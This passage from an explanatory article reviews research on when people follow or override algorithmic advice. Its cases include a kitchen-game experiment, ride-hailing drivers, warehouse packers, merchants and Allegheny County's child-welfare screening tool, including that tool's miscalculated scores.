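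A separate group, who had only played with the chef and had to imagine the kitchen without him, favoured never letting the server cook. Experience of the smaller kitchen had apparently moved players from giving the server no burgers to giving him one, which was the right direction but too small a change. They may have stopped there because the first burger cuts the cooking time from 32 steps to 24, which is easy to notice, while the second saves only one more step, and only if the player also rearranges the other tasks.

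### Results after the chef left

Bastani and colleagues then randomly assigned new players to receive one of the three tips or no tip, and analysed results from 1,011 of them. The average times come from their *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Tip | Average steps, first round without the chef | Average steps, final round | Finished in 34 steps in the final round |
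|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 | under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" (algorithm) | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" (players) | 38.26 | 37.62 | under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" (simpler program) | 38.74 | 38.37 | under 1% |

In the first round, the players' tip helped almost as much as the algorithm's. In the final round it still helped a little, but less than the algorithm's, because no one who follows the players' tip can finish in 34 steps.

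The simpler program's tip was correct, yet people who received it finished more slowly than people with no tip. Plating comes late in a round and didn't hold up the kitchen, so knowing who should plate gave players little help with the earlier decisions. Players with the algorithm's tip often worked out for themselves that the sous-chef should plate twice, but players with the plating tip didn't work out how to handle the cooking.

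The algorithm's tip helped players unevenly. About a fifth of those who saw it found the best plan, but on average the group finished only 0.7 steps sooner than the group without a tip. The results also leave out many weaker players, because the analysis excluded nearly half of the 1,965 people who started this version for reasons such as failing an attention check or taking more than 45 steps in a round.

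### The best tip and the tip people accept

Lee and Sinchaisri report that 83% to 88% of players, depending on the round, followed the tip from other players, but only 24% to 48% followed the algorithm's. Algorithm aversion can't explain this gap, because Bastani and colleagues didn't tell players where a tip came from, so players were reacting to what it recommended. In a pilot study with 90 players, adding the words "Tip from AI Algorithm" made no significant difference to how many followed the tip, although a study that small could easily miss a modest effect.

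The gap does exaggerate how persuasive the players' tip was. People who saw no tip let the server cook once about as often as people who had read that they should. A better measure of a tip's value is roughly

(share who follow it − share who would have done the same anyway) × steps saved by each extra follower

A tip that saves more steps can help the average player less if fewer players follow it. If a tip saves 2 steps but only 10% of players follow it, the average gain is 0.2 steps. An easier tip that saves 1 step and is followed by 30% gains 0.3. The kitchen algorithm chose its tip only by the steps it would save, and that tip still did best on average. Some designers have instead tried accounting for partial compliance when choosing advice for drivers.

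### Learning to trust a tip by trying it

Compliance with the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. To find out why, Lee and Sinchaisri examined written comments from 247 players who had seen the tip. Some treated it as a rule and built a plan around it. Others took it as a hint to use the server more, or as something to test. Many dismissed it at first and came back to it when their own ideas stopped working.

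One player ignored the tip for two rounds and took 38 steps each time. That player then let the server cook twice and finished in 36 steps, then 34. Another player tried the tip at once, took 41 steps, decided it was bad advice and finished every later round in 38. Both got quick, accurate feedback about their times. But the second player's 41 steps came from a first attempt at an unfamiliar plan, so they were weak evidence of how well the plan could work with practice.

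Players had good reason to doubt the tip, an anonymous sentence with no explanation that contradicted what they had just learned about the server. It was still worth testing. Suppose a player who usually takes 38 steps, and so earns 15 cents a round, gives up one round's bonus to try the tip. If the trial leads to the best plan, each of the three remaining rounds pays 60 cents more, or $1.80 in total. The trial is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 8%. In the final round, with no later rounds to benefit, that chance would have to exceed 20%. A person who thinks advice is probably wrong can therefore be right to test it early but refuse it later.

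In their comments, players mentioned several other reasons for giving up. Some couldn't fit the tip into a plan. One wondered whether chopping counted as cooking, and another lost track of how often the server had cooked. Lee and Sinchaisri then asked 60 new players about these barriers.

| Barrier to using the tip | Players who agreed |
|---|---|
| It felt counterintuitive | 65% |
| Trying it led to bad results | 57% |
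| Testing it might reduce their pay | 57% |
| It was difficult to put into practice | 47% |
| They lost track of how often the server had cooked | 38% |
| They weren't sure what it meant | 25% |

Players who found the tip counterintuitive, difficult or harmful to their results were less willing to follow it from the second of the four rounds onwards, and the link was strongest for harm to results. Before the first attempt, none of the three was clearly linked to what players intended to do, which suggests that trying the tip influenced them more than their first impression of it. However, the 60 respondents answered after the game, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

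In the first two rounds without the chef, players' stated intentions to follow the tip were not significantly related to whether the server cooked twice. Players who meant to follow the tip but failed had a problem of skill, and it would be a mistake to count them as distrustful. The tip also helped some sceptics indirectly. Around half of the players who at first thought it was probably flawed said it had drawn their attention to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

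### Paying people to follow the tip

Bastani and colleagues tested whether pushing people to comply would make them faster, as it should if reluctance were the only obstacle. All 1,496 new players saw the algorithm's tip, "server should cook twice," at some point. One group received the full bonus in the first two rounds without the chef if the server cooked twice, however long the round took. A second group read that most of the best players had adopted the rule. A third got both treatments, and a fourth saw the players' "cook once" tip for a round before seeing the algorithm's. The fifth saw only the algorithm's tip.

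Payment raised compliance in the final round by 18 percentage points, although the payments had ended two rounds earlier. Payment and social pressure together raised compliance by 13 points, and social pressure alone by 8. The gradual introduction made no meaningful difference, and some players seem to have found the change in advice confusing.

Speed improved much less. The paid group finished 0.4 steps sooner than the group that saw only the tip, while the group that got the combined treatment finished 0.01 steps sooner. Social pressure alone had no detectable effect on speed. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people fail to comply partly because they can't make the tip work, and that getting them to comply doesn't solve that problem.

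Payment improved the average by only 0.4 steps, which is the gain to expect if 18 more players in every 100 follow the tip and each saves the predicted 2.3 steps. By the same reasoning, the combined treatment should have saved 0.3 steps, but it saved almost nothing. Together, the results leave it uncertain how much an extra follower gains, but they show that a manager can't use the compliance rate as a substitute for measuring performance.

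More exact instructions would remove some of the difficulty but might reduce learning. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri used a game about charging an electric car on a long drive. Some players saw an exact amount to charge, and others saw a general rule, such as charging enough for the next two stretches of road. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible time to 1 for the best. In a first experiment with 90 people, those with exact advice scored 0.95 in the last round with advice under difficult traffic, compared with 0.65 for those with the general rule.

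A second experiment, with 400 people, included rounds after the advice had ended. When the road stayed the same but the expected traffic changed, players who had seen the general rule without any explanation scored 0.87, and those who had seen exact amounts scored 0.72. The two groups did not differ on a longer, unfamiliar road. So working out how to apply advice can teach people something useful, but it may not carry over to a very different problem.

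### Advice to keep looking

The kitchen tip stayed the same from round to round, but other advice changes constantly. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to changing advice. In each task, participants made 70 choices among ten boxes and received points for each choice. Each box had its own average, but a single choice could earn well above or below it. Participants had to balance trying unfamiliar boxes against returning to the best one so far.

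In the second half of the experiment, most participants also saw an algorithm's recommendation before each choice. It picked the box with the highest value of

estimated average + *φ* × uncertainty

where *φ* sets how strongly the algorithm favours boxes it knows little about. Suppose a participant has opened one box ten times, so that its estimated average is 58 with an uncertainty of 3. An unopened box has an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. With *φ* = 0.4, the familiar box wins by 59.2 to 54. With *φ* = 3.3, the unopened box wins by 83 to 67.9, although it will probably pay less this time.

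In simulations, the least and most exploratory versions earned the same number of points, about 61 per choice, and a middle version with *φ* = 1.4 earned 62. But people's choices matched the recommendation 57 times in 70 with the least exploratory version, 54 times with the middle one, and only 35 times with the most exploratory one.

Some of these matches are coincidence, since a person who has settled on a favourite box will agree with an algorithm that keeps recommending it. Bao and colleagues therefore used earlier tasks without advice to estimate each person's own habits, then estimated how far the recommendations shifted that person's choices. The pattern remained. The researchers had expected people to prefer an algorithm that explored about as much as they did, but similarity didn't make people follow it more. They followed it most when it explored less than they did.

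Bao and colleagues suggest that people took steady recommendations as a sign of expertise. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A simpler possibility is that people resist advice that requires a short-term loss. Advice to try an unfamiliar box usually means accepting a worse payout now for information that may help later, much as the kitchen tip meant accepting a slow cook now for a faster finish. Players resisted the kitchen tip even though it was perfectly consistent, so consistency can't be enough when following the advice seems to hurt their results at first.

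Ignoring the exploratory algorithm also made its advice look worse. An unopened box stays uncertain, so the algorithm keeps recommending it or others like it, and its recommendations begin to seem random. Participants with this version averaged 60.0 points, not clearly better than the 58.9 averaged by people without advice. In the later journal version of the study, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) report that people were reluctant to follow the exploratory advice whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before, so the cycle may have increased their reluctance but didn't start it.

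## Drivers, warehouse packers and merchants who override recommendations

In the kitchen and box games, players earned more from good advice. Workers can't always assume that they will benefit from following their employer's software. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Asian ride-hailing platform that had begun recommending where drivers should go to find passengers. The algorithm was designed to improve efficiency across the whole platform, and drivers often ignored it.

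Liu and colleagues studied how drivers responded to the recommendations, using their rollout, detailed records of individual tasks, and driver surveys. They found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that hour, or when other drivers were doing something else. Drivers copied each other most when they were uncertain. Those who had more experience or had seen the algorithm's advice turn out well copied others less and used the algorithm more.

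A driver's own experience may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose anyone who waits at a certain corner at 5 p.m. has a 60% chance of finding a passenger within ten minutes. About 9% of drivers will succeed at most once in their first five visits, and may reasonably conclude it's a bad corner. The platform has records of far more visits, but they won't show that the police are about to close the road for a football match, which the driver may have heard on the radio.

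A driver who goes elsewhere also doesn't find out what the recommended place would have been like. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people see how a machine performed only when they choose to act. In that model, even a rational person may never learn how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

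### When the advice serves someone else

Suppose ten drivers are waiting at a station where eight people will soon want a ride, so each driver has an 80% chance of getting a passenger. A nearby suburb has no drivers, and there is a 60% chance that one person there will want a ride. If one driver moves to the suburb, the platform can expect 8.6 rides instead of 8, and the nine who stay each have an 89% chance, but the driver who moves has only a 60% chance.

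Refusing to move would not be a misjudgement. The driver may fully agree with the platform's predictions, and then a payment for moving might change the decision but a clearer explanation would not. In Lee and See's terms, the driver doubts the system's purpose, not its performance. Liu and colleagues' findings fit both kinds of doubt. A driver who remembers bad evenings in the suburb may be wrong about demand there, or may have noticed that going there mostly helps other people.

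Drivers have some reason to suspect that a platform's algorithms don't put their interests first. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, found that a leading Asian ride-hailing company's trip assignments favoured drivers who worked long hours and stayed on through midday or late at night. The favoured drivers earned 8% more per hour.

*The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* describes a Singapore taxi company whose drivers could look at a trip before deciding whether to bid for it. One driver may gain by holding out for a good trip, but if all drivers do so, more taxis stand empty and customers wait longer.

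### Other drivers as evidence

Copying other drivers can be reasonable, depending on how they chose where to go, which a driver can't tell from inside a car. Suppose an algorithm is right 75% of the time about which of two areas is better, and each driver is right 60% of the time. A driver with no other evidence sees three colleagues heading for the area that the algorithm advised against. If all three decided independently, the chance that the algorithm is right falls to 47%, so the colleagues' choice is slightly more likely to be right. If two of them followed the first, those two add no evidence and the chance that the algorithm is right is 67%.

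Crowding also makes a location less valuable, so a station that is good for five drivers may be poor for a sixth. An algorithm that spreads drivers out has to send some of them away from the crowd. Even when it works as intended, its advice will often conflict with what other drivers are doing. A driver who takes that conflict as a sign of bad advice will reject some of the platform's most useful recommendations.

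### Packers and their boxes

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm specifies which box packers should use for each order and in what sequence they should pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Overall, these departures increased packing time.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of deviation. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something that leads to a better solution. For example, the algorithm did not account for whether items could be folded or compressed, so packers could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than the one prescribed. In a "complexity deviation", the packer cannot or will not follow the instructions exactly and uses a larger box, perhaps because fitting everything into the prescribed one would take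 too much fiddling.

Counting only overrides would not show whether packers chose a larger or smaller box, although the direction of the change is a good clue to the reason. Packers who choose a smaller box also learn whether they were right sooner than most people who override an algorithm, because they can see immediately whether the box closes.

Sun and colleagues then built a new version of the algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

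The time saved is better evidence of improvement than the fall in overrides, since an algorithm can always reduce overrides by recommending what people were going to do anyway. Whether the change was worthwhile also depends on the cost of any extra cardboard and van space. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write that the targeted orders were those with more than a 50% chance of an override, yet under the old algorithm packers chose a larger box for only 29.5% of the targeted packages. If both figures refer to the same packages, the predictions were too high, and most of those orders would have gone into the original box without trouble.

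### Merchants who know about new products

A car parts retailer ran an experiment to measure the value of letting its merchants override an automated decision tool (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*). The merchants overrode 71.24% of the tool's recommendations, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

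The average combines opposite effects. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet read this as a sign that merchants have more of an advantage when the tool has little sales history. For instance, a merchant might know that a popular car is just getting old enough to need a certain part, while the tool has only a few months of sales data. The merchant probably has less to add for a part that has sold steadily for fifteen years.

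The break-even rule from the emergency doctor's case also applies here, with the tool's accuracy measured separately for new and old products. Based on these results, the retailer would probably have done better by allowing overrides only for growing products than by allowing all of them or none. That policy comes from one retailer's data, but *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. Their overrides did harm when they were responding to pressure from stakeholders or to badly designed incentives.

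The value of an override also depends on the quality of the recommendation it replaces. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* examined a lender whose local sales staff could adjust centrally set prices on car loans. Their adjustments raised profits by about 11%, but the study estimated that a centralised, data-driven system could have earned profits up to 20% higher than the staff achieved. Overriding that system's prices might have been a mistake.

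Removing human discretion can backfire. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, apparently because managers had been using what they knew to match cases with analysts. Suggesting a completion date for each case, a simpler intervention, raised that share by about 4 points. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* describes similar complaints that staffing software overreacts to brief slowdowns and ignores which worker suits which job. These complaints don't establish whether the managers or the software make better staffing decisions.

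Meehl wanted a record of how often people are right when they call a case exceptional. A company can get a fair record by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results with those of the overrides it allows. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did much the same at the online retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets most prices and employees can change them. In one of the two experiments in *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, they limited the business risk by blocking only price changes that were forecast to do relatively badly. The results of that experiment therefore can't show what an average override is worth.

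### Starting from the workers' own forecasts

Kohei Kawaguchi (2021) tried to make an algorithm more acceptable to workers by using their beliefs. The experiment involved a company that runs drinks vending machines in and around Tokyo (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2023). Each week the algorithm chose which products to put in each machine, then used that week's sales to update its estimates. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers who stocked the machines didn't follow it.

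An earlier account by HKUST (2022) adds that workers said they ignored the advice mainly because of the extra work, even though the company rewarded them for higher sales. The best performers were more likely than others to ignore it. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. After this, some workers followed the algorithm, and high performers became more likely than others to do so.

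The effect was small and has at least two explanations. Workers may have trusted the algorithm more because it used their opinions, or its recommendations may have moved closer to what they already wanted to do.

Workers' forecasts might also improve an algorithm that has no data on a new product, and sales can correct a forecast that is too high. Suppose a worker predicts that a new drink will sell 30 cans a week, and the algorithm gives this prediction as much weight as two weeks of sales. If the drink actually sells 20 cans a week, the estimate after eight weeks is (2 × 30 + 8 × 20)/10 = 22. A forecast that is too low is harder to correct, because the algorithm may never select the drink, and then there are no sales to reveal the mistake.

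### Averaging by a fixed weight

People who have useful private information may still apply it in the wrong cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one such mistake "naïve advice-weighting". A person averages their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something missing from the algorithm's inputs.

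Suppose an algorithm predicts that two products will sell 100 units each, and a merchant predicts 140 for each. Her forecast for the first is only a hunch. For the second, she knows that a school has just asked for 40 extra units, a request that is not in the algorithm's data.

| | First product: a hunch | Second product: the school's order |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Merchant's forecast | 140 | 140 |
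| Average of the two | 120 | 120 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |
| Error of the average | 20 | 20 |

Averaging makes her follow the algorithm too little in the first case and too much in the second. No other fixed weight would reduce the total error, because if she gives the algorithm a weight of *w*, she misses by 40(1 − *w*) on the first product and 40*w* on the second, a total of 40 for any *w*. She could avoid both errors by using the algorithm's forecast for the first product and her own for the second. An experimenter who measured only her weight of advice would see 0.5 both times, which looks reasonable.

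In an online experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own using a fixed weight, which increased their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used but not how it worked, and their error fell by 25%. A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, which reduced their error by 34%.

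A list of inputs therefore helped, whereas seeing a model's arithmetic had not helped people price apartments in the earlier experiments. This may be because a list shows what the algorithm leaves out. A merchant who learns that it uses last year's sales, price and season can see that it has no record of the school's order. She can then start from 100 and add 40, without having to decide how far she trusts the algorithm in general.

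If the order is already in the algorithm's data, however, its forecast will be 140, and a merchant who adds 40 again will predict 180. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this type of error, in which people neglect the overlap between an AI's information and their own. The value of an AI's advice depends partly on what it adds to a person's existing knowledge, so the most accurate AI is not always the most useful.

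### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Most designers work out the best decision and recommend it, as though everyone will comply. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet asked what a system should recommend if people won't. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability *θ* and otherwise does what they used to do:

actual behaviour = *θ* × recommended behaviour + (1 − *θ*) × old behaviour

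This can turn the best plan into bad advice when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a delivery driver's usual route takes 30 minutes. A route through a tunnel takes 28, but only if the driver also takes an unfamiliar exit afterwards. A driver who uses the tunnel and then turns off at the familiar exit takes 50 minutes. If the driver follows each of the two instructions with probability *θ*, the expected time is

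30(1 − *θ*) + *θ*[28*θ* + 50(1 − *θ*)]

| Chance of following each instruction | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 minutes |
| 50% | 34.5 minutes |
| 70% | 33.2 minutes |
| 90% | 30.2 minutes |
| 95% | 29.1 minutes |
| 100% | 28.0 minutes |

Recommending the tunnel helps only drivers who follow each instruction more than about 91% of the time. For everyone else, the best advice is to stay on the usual route, even though the tunnel is faster. A driver who ignores all the advice does better than one who follows half of it. Some players in the kitchen game had a similar problem when they let the server cook but couldn't build a workable plan around it.

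In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, old practice is worth 0.50 and the ideal plan 0.55. Recommending the ideal plan beats old practice only if people follow it more than 95% of the time, and at 50% the result is worth 0.275. They prove that, for any level of partial compliance, there are problems in which the loss is arbitrarily large. Partial compliance can also help, but only when neither the recommended plan nor the old practice is the best possible. For example, if the familiar exit after the tunnel turned out to be a shortcut, a driver who mixed the two routes would do better than one who stuck to either.

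Other researchers have also concluded that recommendation systems should account for how people respond to them. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that suggesting only the best actions can leave people worse off than no help, and proposes estimating both what a user will accept and what the user will do otherwise. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues that designers should model how a recommendation changes a person's decision, not just how well it predicts the outcome. For ride-hailing, *i-Rebalance* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that considers each driver's preferences and, before making a suggestion, estimates whether that driver will accept it.

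Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's basic model doesn't include people's reasons for departing from advice. It treats a packer who folds a jumper to fit a smaller box the same as one who doesn't bother to pack tightly. If merchants override mostly when they know something useful, as they seemed to with growing products, a designer who treats every override as a return to old habits will discourage the useful ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider versions in which compliance varies with the situation. These would help if someone had already measured where overrides improve results.

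### Whether such advice misleads people

Advice designed around what people will accept may leave them misinformed. The delivery driver who always hears "take your usual route" may never learn that the tunnel is faster, and so never practise the unfamiliar exit. The system's estimate that the driver is unlikely to comply then stays correct partly because of its advice. Compliance can change with experience, as it did in the kitchen game.

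Exaggerating a forecast to offset a merchant's resistance is worse. Suppose the best forecast for a product is 140, but a merchant who believes it will sell 100 always moves halfway towards the advice. A system could announce 180 so that she ends up at 140. A colleague who trusts the system completely would then order 40 too many. The merchant will also see that the system said 180 and sales were 140, which gives her good reason to trust it less. If she now moves only a quarter of the way, the system has to announce 260 to get the same result. She has correctly learned from the sales figures that the announced forecasts are unreliable, when those figures should have helped her calibrate her trust.

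The objection is weaker in the warehouse. A box instruction tells a packer which box to use rather than making a claim about the world, so suggesting a larger box doesn't mislead the packer about anything very important. The objection is stronger when the advice is a forecast or a risk estimate, because people also use these for other decisions.

Employers may have a financial reason not to correct workers who underrate their AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who decide how much effort to put into each project based on how capable they think their AI is. Workers who overrate it put in too little effort, so a more capable AI can lower total output. Workers who underrate it spend too long on each project, which also lowers output. But the firm pays for the AI on every project, so it may earn more when workers take on fewer projects and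 do them more carefully.

A designer can avoid much of the problem by reporting the forecast truthfully and adapting only the recommended action. The delivery system could tell drivers that the tunnel saves two minutes with the new exit and adds twenty with the old one, and suggest the usual route unless they are sure they will remember the new exit.

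## Child-welfare screeners and the scores that were miscalculated

From August 2016 to December 2017, a software fault at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania showed miscalculated risk scores to people deciding whether a child was in danger. No one could ethically do this as an experiment, although a retailer or a warehouse can experiment with its recommendations.

### The tool and the people who use it

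The hotline serves Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate, and they do so in about 44% of cases. An investigation burdens the family, but a child may die if the county doesn't investigate.

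The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped with these decisions since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which had two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Both used county records about the child and the adults involved, including earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history, publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, and public assistance. The tool converted each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score among all the children in the report.

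A call screener questions the caller, looks through the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. In the tool's first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, but staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

Allegheny County still uses the tool in 2026. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), says that staff use the score alongside their own experience. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the county has updated the model several times. The model now predicts only whether a court will remove the child within two years, and the highest-risk reports show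 a warning instead of a number. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a critical investigation of such tools, says that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings.

### The fault

When the tool looked up a family's history during a call, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. A family with six earlier reports could look to the tool like a family with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They studied 11,802 reports on which staff had been free to decide. (A few differences had another cause, such as investigators identifying a different perpetrator after the call.)

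In a follow-up covering 10,946 reports, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) found that the displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in only 22%. Only 10% of the scores were off by more than five points. But a small error can move a score below 18, and 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the mandatory flag did not.

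De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated more of the riskiest reports after the tool arrived, so they hadn't simply ignored it. The overall share of reports investigated stayed at around 45%, but the rate for reports that the corrected scores would have flagged rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. They declined to investigate 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators accepted more than half of those whose score should have been higher for services, compared with 15% of the others.

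The evidence on mistaken flags is much weaker than the evidence on scores that were too low. The follow-up counts only 41 mistaken flags, and if the original data had about as many, the difference between 34% and 43% is four reports.

### Whether staff noticed the errors

Staff could have produced most of this pattern without suspecting that any score was wrong. Suppose a screener never looks at the score, and investigates 60% of families with long histories and 30% of the others. The fault gives some families with long histories a score of 12, which is too low. Among families with a 12, she will investigate 60% of those with the wrong score and 30% of those with the right one, so she will seem to be detecting errors.

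This could happen because the fault wasn't random. It erased parts of a family's history from the tool's inputs, so the reports it affected differed from the others. The screeners still had the correct history in the county's database, and they had heard the caller. The evidence therefore shows that they kept using information other than the score, which is the opposite of automation bias, but not that they knew when to distrust the tool.

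The screen showed the score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop opening the records. Many of the screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new staff who had always had a score might check less.

In the follow-up, Fogliato and colleagues compared the mistakenly flagged reports with similar ones that had a correct score and no flag, accounting for allegation type and worker. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the mistakenly flagged reports, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With 41 reports, neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Staff may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones but still followed them too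 often.

### How workers judged a score that looked wrong

Several years after the fault, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The workers judged a score mainly by asking what had produced it and whether that mattered to the child in the case.

Some of their reasons clearly rested on information the tool didn't have. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who wasn't in the tool's data. Workers also discounted repeated reports when they thought separated parents were making them to get back at each other. But a screener can't be sure of that from a phone call, and a parent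 in a custody dispute may also be telling the truth.

The workers had little official information about how the tool worked, because its designers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The workers taught themselves by betting on what a score would be, and sometimes by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see the difference. Much of what they concluded was right, but their belief that adding people to a report raised the score was only partly true. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators raised it, but adding children lowered it. A worker who overrides a high score because the report lists many children is relying on a mistaken belief.

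The tool predicted events over two years, but the workers sometimes wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A high score for a teenager who was skipping school could be a poor reason to send an investigator that week, even if it accurately predicted later trouble.

### Supervisors and override rules

A screener can't close a high-risk report alone, and a supervisor who agrees to close it must write down why. This helps prevent staff from wrongly dismissing a high score. No such rule applies when they investigate a family with a low score. The difference makes sense if missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit, but it also makes a mistakenly high score easier to follow than to reject.

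The designers meant the written explanation to make people stop and think. The workers told Kawakami and colleagues that writing it was tedious and that they rarely got a useful reply. They also knew that the county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flag. Nobody had told them of a limit, but some believed they had exceeded one in certain months, and said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement.

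That pressure weakens the supervisor as a safeguard and makes the override rate harder to interpret, since a fall in overrides might mean that staff had come to trust the tool or that they had given up challenging its scores. The county would learn more from reviewing a sample of the overridden cases than from counting them, especially if the reviewers judged each case before seeing its score.

### The dispute over race

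Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had followed the tool automatically, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children in the reports where staff had a choice. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, so their overrides appeared to reduce the gap from 20 percentage points to 9.

The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The finding about the gap held up. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction.

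| | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |

*Gap in investigation rates between Black children and white children, in percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues compare reports involving a Black child with all other reports.*

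The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Judging the overrides means comparing staff with the tool alone, and every study that did so found a smaller gap with staff involved. The county's decision to introduce the tool has to be judged against what staff did before, and those results range from no change in the gap to a fall of about three points. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that fall mainly among the highest-risk reports, where the tool recommends an investigation by default.

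Fogliato and colleagues' figure of 15 is probably the fairest estimate for the tool alone, because they assumed the same number of investigations as staff carried out. Under Cheng and colleagues' automatic policy, staff would have investigated more families, which can widen the gap by itself.

A smaller gap also doesn't show that the overrides were correct, because staff may have either spared Black families needless investigations or missed Black children who were in danger. Cheng and colleagues first found the tool alone more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better.

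### Low scores that nobody checks

Accuracy is hard to measure here because the county learns much less about the children it doesn't investigate. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The county will probably find out if a child it investigates was in danger, but without an investigation, a child who is being harmed unnoticed looks the same in the records as a child who is safe.

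Suppose 100 reports alarm the screeners, but the tool's low scores imply that only 13 involve a child in danger. Staff investigate 40 of the reports and find 10 children in danger. The tool could still be right or badly wrong about the whole group, because staff did not investigate the other 60.

| | If the tool is right | If the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In danger among the 40 investigated | 10 | 10 |
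| In danger among the other 60 | 3 | 21 |
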